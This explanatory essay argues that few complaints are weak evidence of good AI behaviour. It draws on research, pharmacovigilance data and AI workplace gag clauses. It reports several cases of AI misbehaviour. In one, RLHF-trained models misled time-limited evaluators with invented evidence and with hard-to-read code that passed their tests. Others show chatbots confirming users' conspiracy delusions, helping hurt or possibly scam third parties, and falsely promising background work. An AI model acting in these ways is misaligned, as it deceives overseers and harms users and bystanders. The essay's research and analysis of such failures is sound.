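After RLHF, the readers recognized fewer wrong answers than they would have by tossing a coin. Evaluators' approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators did not put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence, and the wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test.

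In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The preference models didn't see the passages at all, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. Wen and colleagues told them that this was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was learning to persuade instead. They found milder truncation in the programming task but didn't rerun it.

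Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Their criticism is about how the models became misleading, so the human results are still good evidence of what motivated people miss when they have a few minutes to check a persuasive wrong output. The results are much weaker evidence that ordinary training makes outputs persuasive in this way. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on user ratings, but they doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is when a developer trains on paid raters' judgments.

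### Harm that comes later or to someone else

Users who can't judge an answer may still react when it affects them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used such reactions to look for misbehavior by OpenAI's ChatGPT. AI models searched past conversations for users whose mood worsened, then looked for anything the chatbot had done that might explain it. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. In some of these conversations the user described the problem, and in others the only sign was a change in the user's tone. Users seemed unable to notice some of the violations.

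Several of Sheahan's examples involve delayed harm. One user asked for a program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, which the user discovered only after running it. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, though it could not work that way. If these users had rated the answers when they received them, they might well have given a thumbs-up.

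In other cases, no single message is bad enough to complain about. ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages to one user with the same offer of help, when it could have taken the obvious next step. The user eventually told it to stop.

The method also found some harm to third parties, but partly by luck. ChatGPT gave one user step-by-step advice on how to make a girl cry. The judges found this conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. ChatGPT broke a Model Spec rule meant to protect the girl, who took no part in the conversation. If she had replied quickly, the user's mood would probably have improved and the method would have missed the case.

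In another conversation, ChatGPT advised a user against asking for money, then polished the user's message asking someone for a gift card. Such requests are common in romance scams. The judges noticed the conversation only because the message described the sender as distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". Whether ChatGPT broke its own rules depends on whether the user had revealed an intention to deceive, but the recipient could have lost money either way.

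### Misbehavior that users welcome

The best evidence on users who like what may be harming them comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person's beliefs become less accurate, or that her value judgments or actions no longer fit her own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values or what she did afterwards, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

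Researchers distinguished three kinds of distortion in conversations with Claude. A conversation has severe "reality distortion potential" if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information. Value judgment distortion can occur when a user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, and action distortion can occur when a user lets Claude make personal decisions, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

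AI models rather than people read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four factors that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability.

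The researchers compared Opus's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, using all seven scales. Opus chose the same level as the person in 74% of the 350 ratings and was within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only when the right answer was "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The reported rates may therefore be a little too low, though false positives would push them the other way. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

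Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. According to Anthropic, the rates were about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Although these rates are low, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The most common cause was Claude agreeing too readily with what users already believed. In some of the worst conversations, it told users they were right about elaborate conspiracies against them, and the users took each confirmation as further proof.

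Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that users had actually been harmed. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user's value judgments had become distorted, but they warn that this shouldn't be "interpreted as evidence of absence". Their method could detect such harm only if the user recognized it and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user may regret following Claude's advice but never return to say so, or may take years to realize that she has slowly lost touch with her own values. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see harm that built up over several.

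OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. The caution is that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

To find out how users felt about these conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average for conversations with distorted actions, which often contained expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". It was also below average for conversations with distorted value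 judgments, but the researchers had no confirmed example on which to test the classifier for those.

This looks like a real case in which silence is slight evidence against the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-down to 20% of ordinary rated conversations but only 15% of those that distort reality. The lack of a thumbs-down then multiplies the odds of distortion by 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06. This raises the estimate slightly, whereas a developer would assume that silence lowers it. The calculation applies only to rated conversations. If users are also more likely to rate conversations that distort reality, the ratio for all conversations could be different.

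Perhaps many of these users gave higher ratings because they got the help they wanted, since potential for distortion isn't the same as harm. Users also rated entire conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer at the crucial moment. A general fondness for personal conversations doesn't easily explain the higher ratings, because the pattern was similar across topics. Getting the help they wanted is least convincing as an explanation for users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them, because they gave good ratings even though harm had probably occurred. Ratings fell among users who regretted their actions, who had discovered the problem.

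A test by Sharma and colleagues suggests that developers can't count on a standard preference model to steer an AI away from disempowering answers that users like. The test used 360 artificial prompts, chosen from 3,600 as the most likely to draw out such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from samples of increasing size. Larger samples give the preference model more influence over the result. The share of disempowering answers barely changed as the samples grew, so the preference model seemed neither to favor nor to penalize them strongly. However, the prompts weren't typical of real use, and the AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on nearly identical advice.

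### What a search for unhappy users misses

Sheahan's method depends on users becoming unhappy, so these contented users are a serious gap. Even apart from them, the method probably misses most violations. Suppose the mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and violations occur in 2% of these and 1% of the rest. There are then 200 violations in the conversations where the mood worsened and 900 in the others, so 82% of violations are in conversations the method never examines. With this 2-to-1 ratio, the method misses most violations unless the mood worsens in at least a third of all conversations. Sheahan reports only the ratio between the two rates, so we can't calculate the true share of violations missed.

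The missed violations are also likely to differ in kind from those that are caught. A user who asks whether strangers are following him, and is told that they are, may be grateful that someone believes him. His mood would give the judges no reason to look at the conversation. A developer that used only this method could find and fix many irritating habits, such as the repeated offers of help, while learning little about flattery. If its list of known problems then got shorter, it might wrongly conclude that its chatbot had almost no problems left.

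Sharma and colleagues avoided this gap by sampling conversations at random, whatever the users' mood. But they had to decide in advance what to look for, whereas Sheahan's judges could discover kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed. It should be possible to combine the two methods by asking judges the same open question about randomly chosen conversations. This has become more practical as models have improved. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o1, and its severity estimates were closer to those of human experts.

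Better judges of conversations would still miss what happens outside them. If an agent discards an error message and then reports success, a judge that reads only the chat sees just what the user saw. To catch this, the judge would need the agent's full record of commands, and perhaps access to the computer the agent used.

### Whether harm eventually surfaces

A long silence can be reassuring even if a short one isn't, because some serious harms come to light sooner or later. The user with the spreadsheet found out as soon as the code ran, and some of the people who sent messages that Claude had written regretted them instantly. If a harm is sudden, large and easy to trace to the AI, a developer that has heard nothing for a year has good evidence that it is rare.

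For slower harms, the sensitivity depends on how long the developer has waited. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people a month bad advice about their pensions, and each of them discovers the mistake exactly a year later and complains. The sensitivity is 100% in the long run. But nine months after the release, 9,000 people have received bad advice and nobody has complained, just as if the advice had been good, so the likelihood ratio of silence at that point is 1. When the first complaint arrives, about 12,000 people have received the advice, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Counting only conversations that are at least a year old would fix the calculation, but the developer would learn nothing about its newest model.

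People can also notice a harm without knowing its cause, like a woman who blames the tax office for a deduction her chatbot made up. Other harms, such as a hiring model's bias against certain names, stay hidden until someone compares the results for many applicants.

Experience does not always correct false beliefs. Most of the users in whom Sharma and colleagues found signs of adopted false beliefs kept believing them, even when they had lost money or damaged relationships. Some had built theories in which everything that happened confirmed that people were persecuting them, so they took each new event as more evidence. Their relatives may well notice that something is wrong, but they haven't read the conversations and can't give the AI's responses a thumbs-down.

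## The effort of reporting and what reporters gain

Many people who notice that an AI system has misbehaved never tell its developer, even when they have nothing to fear from speaking up. Reporting takes effort, and most of the benefit usually goes to other people.

### When a report is worth the effort

In a simple model, a person reports a problem if

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the report changes something, *v* is what the change would be worth to her, and *c* is the cost of reporting in time and effort. Fear of retaliation or of breaking a contract would add to *c*, but here the only cost is effort. Her decision depends on what she believes about these quantities, so a user who wrongly thinks that nobody reads complaints won't send one.

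Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot tells a traveler that her airline allows a free suitcase when it doesn't. She discovers the mistake before she flies. Describing it to the developer would take three minutes, which she values at $1, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that her report would lead to a fix. A fix would be worth $2 to her, because she may ask again next year, and an average of $5 to each of 10,000 other passengers. Her own expected gain is 1% × $2, or two cents, so she doesn't report the mistake. The expected gain to the other passengers is 1% × $50,000, or $500.

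Silence is more informative when a complaint would help the person who makes it. If a company's chatbot overcharges a customer by $50 and she notices, she can get her money back by complaining, so a lack of such complaints is fairly good evidence that overcharging is rare. Silence is much weaker evidence that the chatbot rarely gives wrong baggage advice, because the people who discovered the mistake have already solved their own problem.

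A quicker form would change the traveler's decision only if it took less than four seconds, which is all that two cents pays for at $1 for three minutes. That is long enough to click a thumbs-down button but not to explain what was wrong, and a developer is less likely to fix a problem that nobody has described. A $1 reward would also work, but it would attract complaints from people who had found nothing wrong and so raise the false-alarm rate.

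Concern for other people could also be enough to make her send the report. If she values a dollar for a stranger at one cent, the benefit to the other passengers is worth $5 to her, so she sends it. But she would have to know that thousands of people were getting the same wrong answer, and she sees only her own conversation.

More witnesses don't necessarily make a report more likely, because each can hope that someone else will report. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that a single report is certain to get a fault fixed, that the fix is worth $2 to each witness, and that reporting costs $1. A witness who knows she is alone will report. If there are two witnesses who behave alike and can't coordinate, in this model each reports half the time, so there is a 25% chance that neither does. As the number of witnesses grows, the chance that nobody reports rises towards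 50%. Real people are less calculating, but a developer shouldn't assume that someone must have reported a fault just because thousands of people saw it.

Other users often stand to gain from one person's feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots. They used an AI model to identify which of these should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Correcting a false claim would qualify, but asking for a pasta recipe to be vegan would not, because it reflects one user's taste. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

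The same study suggests how developers could underestimate the value of reports. When AI models rewrote the faulty answers, the user's feedback raised the share of problems they solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had an AI judge compare the rewrites made with and without feedback in cases where only the one made with feedback had solved the problem. The judge chose the successful rewrite in only 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on such a judge might conclude that complaints are useless and stop acting on them, which would lower *p* for everyone. The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI judge decided which problems counted as solved, and it often disagreed with people about the real conversations.

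### How rarely people rate AI systems

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant in the software that Google's programmers use to write code. Over nine weeks, 372 randomly chosen regular users sent it about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 of its replies (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Both figures include thumbs-up ratings, so complaints were even rarer.

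An AI model also classified the tone of each message that followed a reply, and labeled about 2,500 as negative, such as a demand to fix something that still didn't work. Only 32 replies received both a rating and a response with a clearly positive or negative tone, so the programmers rated at most 32 of the roughly 2,500 replies that drew a negative response, or 1.3%. Nam and colleagues checked 50 of the negative messages by hand and agreed with 85% of the model's labels. Correcting for these errors raises the limit only to about 1.5%.

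These programmers had noticed a problem and cared enough to type a message about it. A message to the assistant might get them a working answer within seconds, while a thumbs-down would mostly help Google and other programmers. The simple model predicts this pattern, though some of the programmers may have felt they had already reported the problem by telling the assistant.

Three other products show a similar difference between what people do for themselves and what they do for the developer. *UXBench* (2026) analyzed conversations with a chat assistant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system comments on research papers, and *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers tools that write reports on the scientific literature.

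| Product | Action that helps the user | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Negative message: 7% of messages | Thumbs up or down: 0.6% of replies |
| Chat assistant in *UXBench* | Repeated request: 10,337 in 40,000 sessions | Dislike: 65 in 40,000 sessions |
| AI comments on research papers | Marking a comment as resolved: 4.9% of comments | Vote: 2.5% of comments, of which 1.0% down |
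| AI reports on the literature | Clicking a link: at least 15% of reports from one tool | Thumbs up or down: under 2% of reports |

The actions in the middle column don't all mean the same thing. Clicking a link is usually a good sign, and people can repeat a request for reasons other than a bad answer. But each action helps the user with her own task and is more common than rating.

Effort can deter people from reporting even when they would benefit from it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined how often people flagged unwanted videos recommended by a video platform. Flagging a video should improve a person's own recommendations, but 60% of users flagged at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Flagging took several steps, and skipping the video was easier.

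Researchers have also looked for feedback in the text of conversations. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search a public collection of ChatGPT conversations for messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *Feedback by Design* (Nikhil Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as 38,992 conversations with feedback out of 1.02 million, or just under 4%. *WildFeedback* itself reports 12.8% of 148,715 conversations, a smaller group that excludes those with only one user message, in which the user left without replying to the answer. That is only about 19,000 conversations with feedback, so the counts differ as well as the percentages, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the dataset.

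The rate also depends on what counts as feedback and how it is identified. When checked against human labels, GPT-4 found only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labeled a small sample of conversations, including some from the same collection. They counted any rephrased request or question about missing information as feedback, and found it in more than half of users' messages in the later parts of conversations. Someone could therefore cite a real study to describe feedback in this collection as either rare or very common.

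### Why a low rating rate doesn't give the sensitivity

It is tempting to conclude from a rating rate of 0.6% that users report 0.6% of misbehavior. But the rating rate is a share of all replies, and sensitivity is a share of the replies in which the system misbehaved. If the system misbehaves in a share *m* of its replies, then

share of replies with a complaint = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *f*.

A developer can measure the left side directly, but *m*, *s* and *f* are all unknown. Suppose users complain about 0.3% of replies, and only when the system has misbehaved. If the system misbehaves in 0.3% of replies, users report every case. If it misbehaves in 3%, the sensitivity is 10%, and if it misbehaves in 30%, the sensitivity is 1%. If instead every complaint is about a reply that was merely dull, the sensitivity is zero. To distinguish these possibilities, the developer has to count misbehavior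 without relying on complaints.

The same problem applies to the finding that programmers rated at most 1.5% of the replies that drew a negative response. That figure is closer to a sensitivity, because it is a share of the replies people disliked. But people can dislike a correct answer, and they can like code with a bug they haven't found.

Ratings may also miss serious problems. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons when an answer was irrelevant or unhelpful. When they thought a problem was more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some ignored the buttons at first and looked for another way to report it. Some thought the thumbs were a simple vote and didn't realize the buttons led to a detailed form. The study also tested a flag next to the thumbs, but some participants couldn't tell how it differed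 from a thumbs-down.

If a user has to look for the right form, *c* includes the effort of searching, and she may give up. A developer who tracks only thumbs-down clicks could then catch a larger share of dull answers than of dangerous ones. The users who do rate answers aren't typical either. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation platforms, few people give explicit feedback, and more expressive people are overrepresented among those who do.

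### Why people find it hard to correct a chatbot

Nikhil Sharma and colleagues wanted to know why people who give each other useful feedback at work or school give so little to chatbots. They interviewed 11 experienced users from technology companies and universities, and 5 people, including school teachers and retirees, who had used chatbots only for simpler tasks. Most of the feedback discussed in the interviews was corrections made during a conversation, which would have helped the user immediately if they worked.

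The researchers identified four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the user's goal, and she has to explain the task again or start over.
- Verifiability: she can't easily check whether an answer is true or whether the chatbot has followed her correction.
- Communication: she knows that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- Informativeness: the chatbot does too much or too little, and she replies with something like "try again", which doesn't tell it what to change.

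Each barrier makes a correction either more work or less likely to succeed. Many participants repeated their request, started a new chat or switched to another chatbot. One explained, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting". Another said they probably wouldn't try a kind of task again after learning that it took seven prompts. People can therefore become quieter as they gain experience, because they learn that *p* is low or *c* is high. A developer could mistake this for an improvement in the chatbot. Most of the inexperienced users were quiet because they didn't know they could give feedback.

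Nikhil Sharma and colleagues then built an interface called FeedbackGPT to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a change, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel of clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with FeedbackGPT and one with ordinary ChatGPT, and spent at least 20 minutes on each.

| Measure of feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
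|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Says specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Is clearly expressed | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

*The percentages are averages of each participant's share of feedback messages.*

The interface clearly made feedback more specific, though some of the extra length may be highlighted text that the software added to the user's comment. Participants said it was easier to give feedback with FeedbackGPT, but nine of the 20 felt that the burden of finding the right feedback was still on them, and some described more mental effort. They didn't rate their productivity or the finished text significantly higher. In terms of the simple model, the interface seems to have made each correction more useful without reliably reducing the effort of giving it.

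The experiment can't show whether a better interface would get silent users to give feedback. The tasks drew on the participants' own experiences, which the model had no information about, so participants had to give feedback to finish. They were also volunteers from technology companies and universities who already knew how to use chatbots, and each session lasted only about an hour. A user who finds a mistake and wants to move on might ignore the new buttons too.

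### Unreported drug reactions

Medical researchers have measured underreporting of harmful drug reactions far better than anyone has measured underreporting of AI misbehavior. Many countries ask doctors and other health workers to report suspected reactions to a central system. Researchers can then collect detailed data on a group of patients, find the reactions in it, and check how many were reported.

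*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median underreporting rate was 94%, a sensitivity of 6%. With that sensitivity and no false alarms, silence would multiply the odds of a reaction by 0.94, so it would be almost no evidence that a patient was well. In the middle half of the studies, underreporting ranged from 82% to 98%, so sensitivity ranged from 18% to 2%, a ninefold difference.

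Severity can make doctors more likely to report a drug reaction, but studies have found that most serious reactions still go unreported. In five studies of general practice, underreporting was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In 19 studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

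García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 later studies of the causes of underreporting in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. They sorted the reasons with a list based on the "seven deadly sins" of reporting that the British drug-safety researcher William Inman proposed in 1976. The table shows some of these reasons and how they fit the simple model.

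| Reason | Share of studies that found it | Average share of respondents in those studies | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recognizing a reaction, or not knowing what to report or how | 86% | 38% | No report to consider, or a higher *c* |
| Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% | Higher *c* |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe | 46% | 29% | Lower *p* and *v* |
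| Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% | Higher *c* |
| No reporting form at hand | 34% | 37% | Higher *c* |
| Belief that a single case adds nothing | 28% | 24% | Lower *p* |
| No reply to earlier reports | 9% | 29% | Lower *p* |

The last row shows why the two percentages need separate columns. Few studies found that the lack of a reply mattered, but in those that did, 29% of respondents gave it as a reason, almost as many as blamed a lack of time or interest. The first percentage may be low partly because few researchers asked about replies.

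These reasons also come from surveys, and a doctor may find it easier to blame a missing form than to admit that she didn't care. None of the 65 studies adequately described the people who didn't respond. This is a serious gap because someone who ignores a survey about reporting probably ignores reporting forms as well.

García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change in the main causes of underreporting since their earlier review in 2009. Training increased reporting, but the effect faded. Financial incentives also increased reporting. Some health workers said a personal reply had encouraged them to report, and replying takes an AI developer very little effort.

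### What carries over to AI

The medical evidence makes it hard to believe that people will report most AI misbehavior just because it is serious and a reporting system exists. Doctors have relevant training and a professional interest in their patients' safety, yet most drug reactions went unreported. The belief that drugs on the market must be safe resembles the assumption that a large AI company has tested its product. Such a belief can sustain itself, because people who hold it send fewer reports, and the lack of reports then seems to confirm it.

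The 94% figure can't be applied directly to AI faults because it covers most of the reporting chain, including reactions that no doctor noticed or linked to the drug. It doesn't measure how often people keep quiet about problems they have recognized. A developer who multiplied a 6% reporting rate by the estimated share of faults that users notice would count the unnoticed ones twice. Doctors may also have good reasons not to report a mild side effect that is already on the label, while a developer may want to hear about every repeat of a known fault to learn how common it is.

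Reporting a problem with an AI system can be much easier than reporting a drug reaction. A doctor has to describe the patient and the treatment, but a user can click once, and the developer may already have the whole conversation. This should raise the sensitivity for problems that users recognize. But a doctor often knows what a drug reaction looks like, while few chatbot users can recognize a subtle error in legal advice. The true sensitivity could therefore be well above 6% for some kinds of AI misbehavior and close to zero for others.

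## Norms, penalties and legal duties

People also keep quiet about AI misbehavior because they fear what will happen to them if they speak. An engineer who catches her company's model lying may have a good reporting form and plenty of time to fill it in, and still worry about her manager or the contract she signed. In the simple model of reporting, this fear adds to the cost *c*:

*c* = effort + *q* × *L*,

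where *q* is the chance of punishment as she sees it and *L* is what the punishment would cost her. If the form takes $1 worth of her time, and she sees a 1% chance of losing a job worth $100,000 to her, *c* is $1,001. A shorter form would save her less than a dollar.

### Why employees withhold what they know

*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines employee silence as withholding ideas, concerns or information about problems from someone who could act on them. An employee who has noticed nothing isn't silent in this sense.

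According to Morrison, people consider whether speaking up will change anything and whether it will harm them. But much silence is automatic. Many employees learned early that challenging a superior is dangerous, and they hold back even when their manager is approachable. Employees may therefore stay silent for a while after a company stops punishing people for speaking up.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Admitting a mistake is one such risk.

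A later review, Morrison (2022), describes research in which speaking up depended most on whether people thought it would have an impact, while silence depended most on psychological safety. If that is right, a developer that visibly acts on suggestions may get more of them and still not hear about the problems people are afraid to raise. The review also describes a finding that employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb the group's harmony.

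For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken (2003) interviewed 40 employees about what they had kept from their managers. The most common topics were management's behavior and the direction of the organization, and employees mainly kept quiet because they feared being labeled negatively or damaging a relationship. Employees at an AI company would probably be more willing to tell their boss that the model is slow than that the boss is releasing it too early.

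### The hospital units that recorded more errors

A study of drug errors in hospitals provides the best-known evidence that a low error count can reflect fear. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but more errors were counted in those units.

The study covered eight units, randomly selected from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. A separate survey about the units went to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists who worked in them, and 159 (55%) replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the errors nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes.

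Units recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. The recorded rate tended to be higher where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74) and where they thought their unit performed better (0.76). A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. The relationship became slightly stronger after adjusting for how ill the patients were, so the better-led units didn't record more errors simply because they had harder cases.

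Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were more willing to report. The blind ranking of openness closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial". Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, and so no blame, showed no relationship with the unit's qualities. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, compared with 0.31 for errors that the chart review also found.

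That last comparison is the most direct evidence that willingness to report was responsible, but with only eight units, the gap between the two figures could easily be chance. Edmondson also accepted that the study couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones. Nobody knows whether every unit made errors at the same rate, but if they did, and the unit with the highest count recorded all of its errors, the unit with the lowest count recorded about one in ten.

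Later research doesn't support a simple rule that more reports mean a healthier team. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective outcomes, and drew no clear conclusion from them. In two of the nine, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, which could mean they made fewer. In a radiation oncology department, doctors felt the most psychological safety of any profession, but professions that felt less of it were more likely to use the reporting system.

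A high or low count of reports is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose two teams test the same AI model, and one logs 24 problems while the other logs two. The second team may be frightened, careless or working on an easier part of the product. The company could find out by having independent testers repeat a sample of both teams' work. If it instead gives the second team a bonus for its low count, both teams will learn to log fewer problems.

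### Contracts that forbid criticism

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticize a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used such agreements with departing staff. They lasted for life, and even acknowledging that they existed was a violation, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

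Someone who stands to lose that much will probably say nothing whether or not she saw misbehavior, so her silence is hardly evidence about OpenAI's models. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders would have had no reason to discount that silence. To them, hundreds of former employees seemed free to criticize the company and weren't doing so, which looked reassuring.

After Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* described leaked documents suggesting that Altman and other senior executives had signed off on the terms. On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former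 Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they complained that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from that time, suggested a way to make silence informative again. Some internet companies used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret order to hand over client data. If they received one, they could delete the statement without breaking the order's secrecy. Similarly, a former employee who is free to criticize OpenAI can say so publicly. If she then offers no criticism, her silence is at least some evidence, but the silence of someone who won't say whether she is free to criticize should count for very little.

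A similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that many staff at the London lab had signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. According to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026), Google says it doesn't apply the clause to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts, but researchers want the old contracts changed too. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits an engineer, Sofia Liguori, with helping to force Google to change its policy on former staff.

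It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause in court. One employee told the Post that its purpose was to intimidate people even "if it's not enforceable". The model supports this view, since *q* is the employee's own estimate of the chance of punishment, which few people will pay a lawyer to check.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes a British government proposal to let victims of crime and workplace harassment speak despite a non-disclosure agreement. Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, wants the change to protect AI insiders as well.

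### Punishment without a contract

Employees can be afraid to speak up even without a gagging clause. In *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, Santiago (2026) reports on a worker at the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The department approved his blog about this and then let him go. The reason for a dismissal is less clear in other cases. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining employees will decide for themselves why the person was dismissed.

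Contract raters have less protection than most employees. Three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, summarized by NYU Stern, found that people who feel powerless at work are more likely to withhold concerns. A rater whose contract can end at any time has good reason to feel powerless. In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's Bard chatbot for a contractor called Appen, warned the US Congress that raters had too little time to check answers and that this could make the product dangerous. Within weeks, Appen dismissed him and several colleagues, citing business conditions. The workers filed a complaint with the federal labor board, alleging retaliation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other raters could see that Stackhouse had lost his job after speaking up.

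Outside researchers can lose their accounts. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen showed in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and banned him again when he opened another account. In its terms of service, the company also threatened to recover its losses from users who knowingly infringed copyright, and an honest test for copying might look like knowing infringement. A researcher who needs access to a model for her next paper may decide not to publish a finding that could get her banned.

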